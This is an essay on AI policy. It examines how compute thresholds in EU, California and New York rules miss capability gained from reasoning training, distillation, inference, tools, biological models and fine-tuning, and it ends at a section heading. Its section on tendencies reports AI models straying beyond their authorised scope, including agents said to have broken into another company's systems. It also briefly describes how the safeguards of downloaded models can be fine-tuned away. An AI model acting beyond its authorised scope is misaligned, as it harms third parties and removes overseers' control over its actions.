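Efficiency gains are a reason to lower a compute threshold over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022. If training efficiency triples each year, the same capability would need about 1,000 in 2024, so anyone who wants to detect such training has to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. The compute needed would fall even faster if AI systems took over part of the research that produces better training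 methods.

Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast to lower a compute threshold. Lowering it at that rate would keep it tied to the same capability, but a slower rate may be enough if society's defences improve in the meantime.

Efficiency gains can also be a reason to raise the threshold. As methods improve, more start-ups and academics can afford a useful model, and rules written for large companies become a heavier burden. Cheaper chips add to that burden without changing what a model of a given size can do. Heim and Koessler agree that this may be a reason to raise the threshold, but point out that the regulator would be accepting more risk in exchange for less work.

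The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold in light of better algorithms and more efficient hardware, so that it reflects the state of the art, but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while growth in the largest training runs is a reason to raise it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the Act contains no formula for the adjustment.

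Lowering a compute threshold as fast as efficiency improves would make it hard to administer. If the EU had cut its threshold to a third each year since 2023, it would now be about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost roughly $260,000 to $460,000 at the same prices. Many universities and small companies could afford that, and most of their models would be harmless.

Pilz and colleagues suggest another way to deal with the followers, which is to use the time between the first discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread. The first developer would tell the government what its model can do, and the government could strengthen defences or control something else an attacker needs, such as synthetic DNA. At the rates in the table, governments would have between seven months and two years before a tenth of the original compute was enough to produce the same ability, but no time if the first developer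 published the model's parameters.

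## Capability that comes from outside the main training run

Developers now get much of a model's capability from sources other than pre-training. They train it to reason, train it on the output of stronger models, let it think for longer before it answers, and connect it to software that searches the web or runs code. Compute thresholds capture these sources poorly, partly because a model's official total leaves out some of the compute behind it, such as the compute used to train the stronger model it learned from. Legislators could fix that with better accounting. But users can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more time or better tools, and no count of training compute will include those gains.

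### Reasoning training

Reasoning training is a kind of post-training in which the developer gives a model problems with easily checked answers, such as mathematics questions, and uses reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions. The model learns to write out its working at length, split a problem into steps and detect its own mistakes. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in late 2024.

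In an essay written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI compares o1 at its high-effort setting with GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably built o1 from. Epoch AI also gives figures for R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model from DeepSeek.

| Model | Test | Before | After | Extra training, as a share of pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-high | GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 48% | 77% | Probably under 10% |
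| GPT-4o to o1-high | MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) | 50% | 95% | Probably under 10% |
| R1-Zero, over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 (a US school mathematics contest) | 10% | 71% | About 20% |

Epoch AI argues that the same extra compute would have changed GPT-4o's scores very little if OpenAI had spent it on more pre-training. Scaling laws support this, since under Kaplan and colleagues' power law, 10% more compute lowers the loss by about 0.5%.

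The comparison of o1 with GPT-4o is only a rough guide to what reasoning training adds. Epoch AI is guessing both that o1 was built from GPT-4o and how much compute the extra training took. Because o1 also uses far more inference compute on each question, the training may not account for all of its gains. The R1-Zero figures at least follow one model through its training. All three tests have short answers that a computer can check, so the gains from reasoning training are probably larger on them than on other kinds of task.

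In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a MIRI fellowship project, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimates that reasoning models have a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 on GPQA and two sets of mathematics problems, meaning that a conventional model would need about ten times as much training compute to match them.

California, New York and the EU all count reasoning training, but they give each operation the same weight as one in pre-training. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and another 9 × 10^23 on reasoning training. Even with every operation disclosed and counted, the total is 9.9 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold. With a compute-equivalent gain of 10, the model would do as well on those tests as a conventional model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the threshold.

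A regulator could set a second threshold for post-training compute, which would be simpler than multiplying reasoning compute by some weight and adding it to the total. The weight would be hard to choose because the gain differs from task to task and, as Epoch AI points out, researchers have little idea how the different kinds of training interact. MIRI's proposed international agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and, separately, post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. An evaluation rule could also use two thresholds, and the second would catch the developer in the example.

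The problem may also shrink as reasoning training uses more compute. Epoch AI reports that developers have increased the compute for it about tenfold every three to five months. If reasoning training starts at a tenth of pre-training compute, one such increase makes the two equal and nearly doubles the model's total training compute. Reasoning training would then at least noticeably raise the total, though each operation might still add more capability than an operation in pre-training.

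### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Each main version of OpenAI's GPT series up to GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, another step of that size would have required about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training for GPT-5. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year.

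GPT-4.5 was a very large model. Epoch AI estimates that its final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that is 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so even the low estimate is above California's threshold. The model seems to have disappointed OpenAI. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes the company thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

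Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to higher returns on post-training. Before reasoning models, most developers spent about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new post-training methods, a model with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could reach the same level, which cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI stresses that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

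OpenAI could have given GPT-4.5 the same reinforcement learning and probably got an even better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have enough time. Reinforcement learning requires the model to attempt many tasks, which is slow and expensive with a large model, and the developer needs many trial runs to get the method right. It also requires a large supply of good tasks, which takes time to build. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead in coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model was quicker to improve and cheaper to run afterwards.

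An agency that ranked OpenAI's 2025 models by training compute would therefore have tested GPT-4.5 before GPT-5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. This is a more serious failure than missing a model that trails the frontier, because GPT-5 was at the frontier when it came out. GPT-5 was prominent enough to be noticed without a FLOP count, but a regulator could more easily miss a model built with the same methods by a company that gets less attention.

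The ranking might have been different if the agency had counted all the compute OpenAI used for development. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. OpenAI's spending on research compute was around $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, according to press projections. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving users. But a company's experiments rarely contribute to only one model, so total development compute is more useful for choosing which companies to watch than which models to test.

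GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most models that set a new standard used less than three times GPT-4's compute, even though the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. Epoch AI expected the pattern to end soon, because post-training was using so much compute that developers could no longer scale it up without increasing the total. It predicted that OpenAI's next flagship would use more compute than GPT-4.5. Anthropic said that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, apparently including post-training, which suggests that at least one leading company was still getting frontier results without that much compute.

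### A student's total can leave out its teacher

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". In the strictest form, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These contain more information than ordinary text, which shows only the token that came next. In a looser form, the student trains on text the teacher generates, called synthetic data.

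DistilBERT, an early distilled model cited in Epoch AI's essay, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Leading developers now routinely distil large models because small ones are faster and cheaper to run. Meta used its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, to train the two smaller ones.

The compute behind a student model consists of training the student, running the teacher to produce outputs for it, and training the teacher. In a hypothetical example, a teacher with 400 billion parameters is trained on 20 trillion tokens, and a student with 20 billion parameters learns from the teacher's probabilities on 10 trillion tokens. Training either model takes the usual six operations per parameter per token, while running the teacher on the student's data takes two because it requires only a forward pass.

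| What the developer counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 1.2 × 10^24 | No |
| The above, plus the teacher's forward passes | 9.2 × 10^24 | No |
| The above, plus the teacher's training | 5.7 × 10^25 | Yes |

The three totals differ by a factor of almost 50, and none of them is a good measure of what the student can do. The first leaves out the source of most of the student's ability. The last counts the teacher's training in full, as though the student had gained all of the teacher's ability, and if the developer made ten students from one teacher, that training would be counted ten times. A regulator that used the high total would evaluate some models unnecessarily, while one that used the low total would miss some models that need evaluation.

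Under New York's original RAISE Act, a student model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million, according to a client alert on the legal news site JD Supra. This rule avoided the problem of adding up the teacher's operations, because the student's status depended on whether its teacher was a frontier model and on the student's own compute cost. The March 2026 amendment dropped the clause and adopted California's definition almost word for word, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A student of a 10^27 FLOP model now falls outside the definition of a frontier model in both states if its own count stays below 10^26.

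The EU's position is less clear. Under the annex on counting compute in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers need not include the compute used to train a parent model for distillation. Yet elsewhere the guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle, and they list distillation among the techniques that make the boundary between models difficult to determine. On that reading, a company's small model could inherit the status of the large one it was distilled from.

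*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's post on the blog Technology's Legal Edge, also reads the guidelines this way. It concludes that the original model's compute counts when deciding whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model. This is hard to reconcile with the annex, and the guidelines are not binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter. The gap is clearest when one company distils another company's model, because the student then has a different provider and nothing in the annex adds the teacher's training compute to the student's total.

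### The dispute over what to count

Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used for pre-training. Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, also includes compute used for other work meant to improve a model before release. Casper and colleagues would count nearly all the compute a developer uses on a project.

| | Heim and Koessler | California and New York | EU guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
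|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it only makes the model safer |
| Generating synthetic data | No | Not mentioned | Yes, unless the data is public | Yes |
| Training a teacher | No | Not mentioned | No | Yes, unless the teacher is openly available |
| Training a reward model | No | Not mentioned | No | Yes |
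| Exploratory research | No | Not mentioned | No | Unclear |

The two states' definition also covers "other material modifications" to a model (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). That phrase most naturally means changes to an existing model, though a regulator might stretch it to cover some of the work marked "not mentioned".

The EU's rule on synthetic data is fairly strict. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. But this compute is often too small to affect whether a model crosses a threshold. Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case, used about 25% of its pre-training budget to generate data. The Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%, so a developer could omit the compute used to generate data for a model like phi-4 and stay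 within the permitted error.

GPT-4o wrote the text for phi-4, and it could write good text because OpenAI had used a large amount of compute to train it. A FLOP total that includes the writing but not GPT-4o's training leaves out most of the compute behind that text.

During reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the main model's answers when there is no simple way to check them, and the main model learns to produce answers that score well. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's researchers partly credited a strong "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers may have to generate and grade millions of answers to build such a model, but the EU's guidelines let them leave its training compute out of the main model's total.

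Casper and colleagues warn that companies will exploit gaps like these by moving work into whatever activities a regulator exempts. They criticise the counting guidelines of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for leaving out abandoned branches of development. They also point to DeepSeek-V3, whose published cost of under $6 million did not include the cost of the R1 model that DeepSeek used as a teacher. They would add a separate threshold based on cost, because human experts can improve a model by writing training data, which uses no compute.

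A developer may not know the numbers needed for a broad count. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, discusses how California's law would apply to a company that fine-tunes an open model such as Alibaba's Qwen. The text seems to require the company to include the original pre-training, but the original developer may never have disclosed the figure. Casper and colleagues would exempt open models and datasets that a developer gets for free from someone else. The exemption would not cover anything the same developer released in the previous six months or so, since a company could otherwise publish a half-finished model and restart its count from zero.

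They would also require an itemised report of what the developer counted and why. Such a report seems more useful than any single definition. If it listed pre-training, reinforcement learning, data generation and teacher models separately, a regulator could spot a small model with a very strong teacher even if the official total stayed low. The regulator could also change the definition later without asking every company for new records.

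Every definition in the table stops counting compute before people start using the model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that reasoning models might escape the AI Act unless regulators stretched its phrase about cumulative training compute "quite far". The Commission's guidelines, published later that year, removed most of the doubt about whether reasoning training counts, but did not address the compute a reasoning model uses when answering queries.

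### Trading training for inference

Users can apply more inference compute to a question in two ways. The model can work through one longer chain of reasoning, or it can make many separate attempts, from which the user picks the best or most common answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls the first method sequential and the second parallel. Accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of the compute, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last.

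The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that greater use of inference compute could make training compute thresholds unreliable. If a developer or user can get more capability from a dollar of inference than from a dollar of training, they will move their spending to inference, and a model's training compute will be a weaker guide to what it can do. He worries most that someone could run a model trained with 10^24 FLOP for so long that it performs like one trained with 10^27.

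Ruiloba Portilla tested this with published scores on four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard expert questions), a mathematics contest, and a test of reasoning over long documents. He grouped the results by how many tokens the models had written and by their estimated training compute, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

The results mostly go against Ord's worry. Scores rose with more tokens and then levelled off for models from every period he examined. At any given token budget, models with more training compute scored higher. The best results required both a large training run and a large token budget.

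Ruiloba Portilla also measured how much additional inference compute makes up for less training compute. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. He reports this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference for one order of magnitude less training. However, his token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, rather than the factor of 25 that 1.4 implies. Both figures fall within an earlier estimate he cites, by Villalobos and Atkinson, of one to two orders of magnitude.

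Both figures are in tokens, not operations, and a smaller model uses fewer operations per token. If a tenfold cut in training compute is split evenly between model size and training data, the model is about a third of the size, and the 14.4-fold increase in tokens is only about a 4.5-fold increase in inference compute. The increase in inference compute may therefore be much smaller than the increase in tokens in both cases. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that tokens are an imprecise measure.

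Ord's extreme case still looks unlikely. Going from 10^24 to an effective 10^27 means making the tenfold trade three times, which would take about 3,000 times as many tokens at a ratio of 14.4 and about 16,000 times as many at a ratio of 25. Extra tokens would probably stop helping long before that, because scores level off. But even one step matters for a threshold, because a patient user of a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold, could get results that an ordinary user would get only from a model well above it. This tenfold step shouldn't be multiplied by the tenfold gain from reasoning training, because much of that gain comes from the longer thinking that the training makes possible.

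The exchange rate between training compute and extra thinking also depends on the task. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and the larger took about nine times as much training compute (4.9 × 10^24 FLOP against 5.5 × 10^23). On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose about five times as fast as the smaller one's when both did more thinking. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service tasks that involve using tools, the smaller model gained more. Each slope comes from only two effort settings, so the exact ratios are unreliable. The larger model generally gained more on the harder tests. This is mildly reassuring, because a small model that gains little from extra thinking on hard problems is less likely to turn out unexpectedly capable of a difficult attack.

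I would put more weight on the general shape of these results than on the numbers.

 

Models with more training compute also tend to be newer and to benefit from better methods, and Ruiloba Portilla had too little data to separate these effects. Most training compute figures for closed models are outsiders' estimates. On most of the benchmarks, newer models can also use more tokens before their scores level off, so the exchange rate between training and inference compute may shift.

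The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts, which may be the most relevant form of inference for some attacks. If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help only someone who can tell which one worked. An attacker trying to break into a computer finds out at once, while someone designing a pathogen would need a laboratory to check each attempt.

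### Using inference to train the next model

Ord's second argument is about inference during development. A developer runs a model with long reasoning on many problems, keeps the best answers, and trains a new model of similar size to produce them with less reasoning. The developer then repeats the cycle with the new model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in a similar way, by training on the results of its own search.

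Ruiloba Portilla finds this argument harder to dismiss, though his evidence for it is indirect. The cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given level of performance has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, which makes large amounts of carefully reasoned text much cheaper to produce. That rate is very uncertain, since a weighted average gives a factor of 32,000, and dropping one unusual performance level brings it down to 27. Developers also increasingly choose small models with long training runs, which are cheap to run. So the conditions for the cycle exist, but public data doesn't show whether any company is running it.

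Better accounting could capture this compute, unlike the compute used when a user has a model think longer. The EU's guidelines already require developers to count the operations that generate private training data, including answers the developer discards. But they don't require developers to count the compute used to train earlier models in the chain, so after several rounds the official total could cover only a small part of the compute involved. California's and New York's definitions don't mention generating data.

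### Tools and scaffolds

A language model on its own can only produce output such as text. A scaffold is software that turns this output into actions. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and sends back the result, which the model uses to produce its next output. The scaffold may also give the model a web browser, a place to keep notes, or copies of itself to share the work.

Epoch AI's essay compares OpenAI's o3 with and without tools. The same model, with the same training compute, does significantly better with tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, gives a Claude model access to outside tools and databases. Epoch AI attributes much of Claude Code's ability to this design rather than to additional training.

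Tools matter for evaluators because many dangerous tasks require taking actions. A model that can explain a software flaw is less useful to an attacker than one that can also scan a network, try an exploit, read the error message and try again. The developer may have trained the model to use such tools, in which case its training compute total includes that training. But anyone with access to the model can write a better scaffold afterwards without adding to the FLOP count.

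A regulator therefore can't deal with tools by lowering the threshold or changing what counts towards it, unless it leaves a wide margin for later improvements. It can instead require developers to reassess models it has already selected. The Commission expects providers of models with systemic risk to assess them continuously, including after release. New York and California require developers to publish a new report when they release a substantially modified version of a frontier model, but a new scaffold built by someone else may leave the model unchanged.

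These duties apply only to models that the law already covers. A model that was below the threshold when its developer finished it stays below it when better tools become available. Unless the Commission designates the model, nobody has to check what it can do with those tools, though the developer may choose to.

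## Dangers that do not rise with general capability

The errors described so far arise because training compute is an imperfect measure of capability. Some errors would remain even if a regulator could rank every model correctly by how well it does intellectual work in general. A specialised biology model would rank near the bottom because it can't answer a question in English. A middling model would hardly move up if someone retrained it for one dangerous skill. Two equally capable models would rank together even if only one of them followed its instructions, and a mediocre chatbot would rank low even if it had 50 million users. Some models near the top would pose no unusual danger.

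### Biological tools

Biological tools are AI models trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences. Scientists use them to predict a protein's shape or to propose new proteins and genes, and most of this work has nothing to do with weapons. But some tools might help an attacker make a virus more transmissible or better at escaping immunity. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, contrasts this with the usual worry about chatbots, which is that they might help a novice do what experts already can. A biological tool might let an expert do something nobody has done before.

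These tools use little compute compared with language models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including some frontier language models. The few biological models with compute estimates used between 10^17 and 10^24 FLOP, and the largest used about a hundredth as much as frontier training runs. Epoch AI thinks a lack of good data limits these models more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for the abilities relevant to misuse.

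The table compares four models with the 10^23 FLOP threshold that the now-revoked Executive Order 14110 set for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". The figure for Evo 2 comes from the formula C ≈ 6ND, where N is 40 billion parameters and D is about 9 trillion DNA base pairs.

| Model | Trained on | Training compute (FLOP) | Covered by the biological threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
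| ESM2-15B | Protein sequences | At least 10^22, but below 10^23 | No |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Protein sequences | About 6 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Galactica-120B | Mostly text, some biological data | Above 10^23 | Probably not |
| Evo 2 | DNA sequences | About 2 × 10^24 | Yes, if the order were still in force |

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found only one model above the threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B, and more than a dozen within a factor of ten of it. Halstead counted three, adding Galactica and ESM3, a newer protein model. Epoch AI thinks the order probably didn't apply to Galactica, because only a minority of its training data was biological.

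The word "primarily" left a larger gap. A general model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically learns from around ten trillion tokens, so its developer could include all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences and biological data would still be a minority of the total. The order did not require a report on such a model unless its training compute exceeded 10^26 FLOP, even if it was better at biology than a smaller specialised model that the order covered.

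Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold for biological models made sense. They argued that a threshold for one field works only if compute tracks danger in that field and few enough developers cross it for a regulator to supervise them. Biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general models, so many more groups can afford to build them. Researchers have also barely studied scaling laws for these tools. Heim and Koessler found a threshold more plausible for broad models such as ESM3 than for narrow tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures. Protein language models would also cross any single threshold long before models that predict specific properties of proteins. According to Epoch AI, the leading models of the first type use about ten times as much compute as those of the second.

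A regulator can learn more from assessments of the tools themselves. The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading AI biological tools for potential misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 were rated "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber". Several of the Red tools can, for example, predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*, adds that the survey began with 1,131 tools and that over 60% of the Red ones are open source. Judging by Epoch AI's figures, probably none of the 13 came near the EU's training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

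A Red rating marks a tool for closer testing but doesn't show that anyone could make a weapon with it. *From prompts to genomes* (2026) notes that AI models have designed working viruses that infect bacteria. It also notes that a plausible sequence isn't necessarily a working genome, because a virus has to copy itself, package its genes and suit its host.

Most biological tools are hard to use without scientific training and programming skills, but general models increasingly supply both. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) reports that coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can operate these tools by following a researcher's plain instructions. A tool can therefore become more dangerous when general models improve, even if the tool itself hasn't changed. An evaluator who tests the agent and the tool separately could miss what someone can do with the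 two together.

### Modified models

Anyone who can train a finished model further can change what it does with a small fraction of the compute originally used to train it. This fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to pre-training compute, and the highest figure Heim and Koessler knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. They also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training, including fine-tuning, can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

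A measure of general capability can miss a large gain in one skill. Suppose an index averages 40 tests, and fine-tuning raises a model's score on one of them from 20% to 80%. The average rises by only 1.5 points. The fine-tuning would also add little to the model's training FLOP count.

This sort of reuse is routine in biology. Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database, 253 are fine-tuned versions of another model, and 58 of those build on Meta's ESM-2 family, which includes ESM2-15B.

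Further training can also undo a safeguard. Evo 2's developers left viruses that can infect human cells out of its training data, and *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that this made the model worse at predictions about human viruses. Epoch AI warns that if a developer shares a model's parameters, other people can train it further to restore such an ability. Developers have tried to make that harder, for example with the "weight-locking" methods mentioned in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), but Epoch AI thinks there may be technical limits to how secure anyone can make an open model.

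Halstead says that once users can download a model, they can usually remove its safeguards easily and cheaply. A language model that no longer refuses dangerous requests may be exactly as capable as before, in which case its place in even a perfect capability ranking would not change.

Testers can deal with lost safeguards more easily than with added skills. If they examined the original model with its safeguards off, their results also apply to a copy whose safeguards someone else has removed. But testers can learn little from those results about a skill that someone adds later. Heim and Koessler recommend that evaluators fine-tune a model themselves to find out what it could become, and that they periodically test improved versions again. Both recommendations depend on a regulator having selected the original model for evaluation.

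### Tendencies

Unlike a capability, which is something a model can do, a tendency is something it is inclined to do whether or not anyone asked for it, such as deceiving users or acting outside the limits of a task. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) point out in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* that a draft of the EU's Code of Practice listed such "model propensities" as a potential source of systemic risk.

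According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The release had been planned for October. Ranking models by ability would not have revealed the reported problem, which was what the model did with its abilities.

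A capability ranking would still have selected GPT-6.1 Astra for testing, since any sensible rule selects a new OpenAI flagship. A step rule is more likely to miss updates, because an update can change a model's behaviour without adding much effective compute. Judging by its version number, GPT-6.1 Astra may have been such an update, but this is a guess.

Nor does more compute push all tendencies in the same direction, as Held and colleagues found in their small models.

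Capability limits how much harm a badly behaved model can do. A weak model that strays from its task will mostly cause problems its user can fix, whereas a strong one might break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. It is therefore reasonable to choose which models to test by capability, as long as the tests cover behaviour as well as skill. This works less well for a moderately capable model that a company has given access to its payments or servers, because the danger depends largely on that access, which a capability ranking does not measure.

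### Reach

A model with many users can do harm that it wouldn't do with few. Röttger and colleagues, whose study the Joint Research Centre published, are mainly concerned with bias. If a chatbot leans slightly to one side on a political question, repeats gender stereotypes or gets facts about climate change wrong, the effect on each user is small, but it could add up across millions of people. A model doesn't have to be near the frontier to have this effect. Röttger and colleagues don't think wide use alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they believe harm of this kind is almost certainly happening already.

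The AI Act already lets the Commission consider reach, since the number of users is one of the criteria for designating a model below the compute threshold. The Commission must also presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

Röttger and colleagues propose a way to count users. Every company that offers people access to a model, whether or not it built the model, would report the following each month if it had enough users overall:

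- the number of registered users who sent the model more than a set number of requests through a website or app
- the number of internet addresses that did so without registering
- the number of customers who did so through an API, the interface that lets other software use the model

The regulator would then add up the reports for each model. In a hypothetical case, a developer's chatbot has 3 million users and a homework app built on the same model has 1.5 million. The developer's API figures count the app as a single customer. Adding the app company's report brings the total to about 4.5 million, although anyone who uses both services is counted twice.

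Röttger and colleagues set no exact thresholds because nobody has the figures needed to choose them. They suggest that companies might start reporting once they have thousands of users, which could cover hundreds of companies, and that reach might count as a risk factor only when a model has millions of users. They reject download counts and other public proxies, which don't show how many people in the EU use a particular model in a given month. They also reject surveys, since people tend to know a chatbot's name but not the model behind it.

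Before a model is released, nobody knows how many users it will have, so an agency can't use reach to choose which unreleased models to test. Monthly reports could also arrive too late, because a company can switch a popular chatbot to a new model in a day, and millions of people would be using it before the first report came in. A regulator could get around this by assuming the new model will keep the old one's users.

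Röttger and colleagues say only that the criterion would be feasible, not that regulators should adopt it. They warn that it would impose duties on more companies, might draw attention away from frontier risks, and would require a regulator to have expertise in social harms as well as security.

### Large models with little special danger

Some large models are weak. Hooker notes that Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. A good measure of general capability would remove Falcon 180B from a tester's list, but it would keep a strong model that lacks the knowledge an attacker needs.

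A compute threshold set for a single field can mislead in the same way. Evo 2 used the most training compute of any model in the table above, so a regulator using the old 10^23 FLOP threshold would have examined it early. But its developers had deliberately weakened it on human viruses, so in that respect it may be less dangerous than a smaller model trained on them, as long as no one trains Evo 2 further.

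Selecting models by the subject of their training data can also mislead. *Protein Set Transformer* was trained on viruses, but its developers judged its risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of those viruses infect humans. They were assessing their own work, but a regulator who selected every model trained on viral data would probably pick many like it.

Unneeded evaluations take up specialists' time, and Hooker describes a severe shortage of government staff with technical experience in AI. Nobody could test all 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database in depth, and CAISI had completed only about 40 evaluations by May 2026. RAND and its partner first narrowed 1,131 tools to 57, and only 13 of those ended up in the highest category. They may have missed dangerous tools among the other 1,074, but they avoided many pointless tests.

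Testing a biological tool can itself be dangerous. Testers usually check whether a chatbot will reveal something experts already know. But Halstead points out that to find out whether a biological tool can design a deadlier virus, someone might have to make and study the virus. Even an evaluation that stops at the design could produce instructions that help an attacker.

Users also lose out if a developer adds strict safeguards to a model that doesn't need them. In interviews reported by NTI, researchers said safeguards on coding agents often get in the way of legitimate biology.

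### Which gaps other rules can fill

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that specialised tools should have their own rules, and Heim and Koessler expect such rules to address part of the risk from low-compute models. Halstead would start with regular government reviews of published research on biological tools, which would avoid dangerous experiments. RAND is building a continuously updated version of its index that could serve this purpose. NTI recommends managed access, in which developers check who is asking to use a tool and restrict access to riskier tools more tightly.

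Other proposals would restrict what an attacker needs besides the model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) would restrict the small share of biological data that is most useful for misuse, on the grounds that using AI increasingly takes less money and expertise than producing such data. Halstead would require companies that make DNA to screen every order, although he thinks future tools might design sequences the screening doesn't recognise.

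Rules for biological tools cover the specialised models that a general filter misses. Data controls and DNA screening would also help with a general model that someone has fine-tuned for biology, because they apply no matter which model the attacker uses. They would not help with a model fine-tuned for hacking, a model that exceeds its authority, or a biased chatbot with millions of users.

Most of these rules are still proposals. Halstead concludes that the AI Act doesn't cover biological tools, and a model that only produces DNA sequences also falls outside the Commission's later definition of a general-purpose model. Few developers voluntarily assess risks or add safeguards. Only 2.5% of the models in Epoch AI's database have a documented risk assessment from before release, and 3.2% have any documented safeguards. Frontier language models make up more than half of each group. NTI's *Risky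 Business* warns that if regulators look only at compute, safeguards for biological tools may come too late.

Defenders can also reply that a first filter doesn't have to catch every danger. This answers the complaint about large, harmless models well, as long as developers can drop their precautions when tests find nothing. The reply also works for dangers that depend on how many people use a model, because regulators can count users after release and apply rules on bias to models of any size. For dangers that depend on a model's tendencies, it works at the frontier, where the filter selects the models that could do the most harm and testers can examine how they behave.

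Nobody has to examine a modified model whose original fell below the compute threshold unless a regulator happens to hear of it. A companion study published by the Joint Research Centre proposes classifying a modified model as a new one when its behaviour changes. This suits the problem better than a FLOP count, but someone would have to test the modified model to find out whether its behaviour had changed.

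## Choosing models by measured capability

An evaluator can also select models by testing what they can do. Under the AI Act, a provider or regulator should use "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" to judge whether a model has high-impact capabilities (Vanschoren, 2025, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*). Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it does. A full evaluation for dangerous abilities takes too long to serve as a screening test, so proposals for selecting models by capability rely on benchmarks, which take hours or days.

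### One score from four benchmarks

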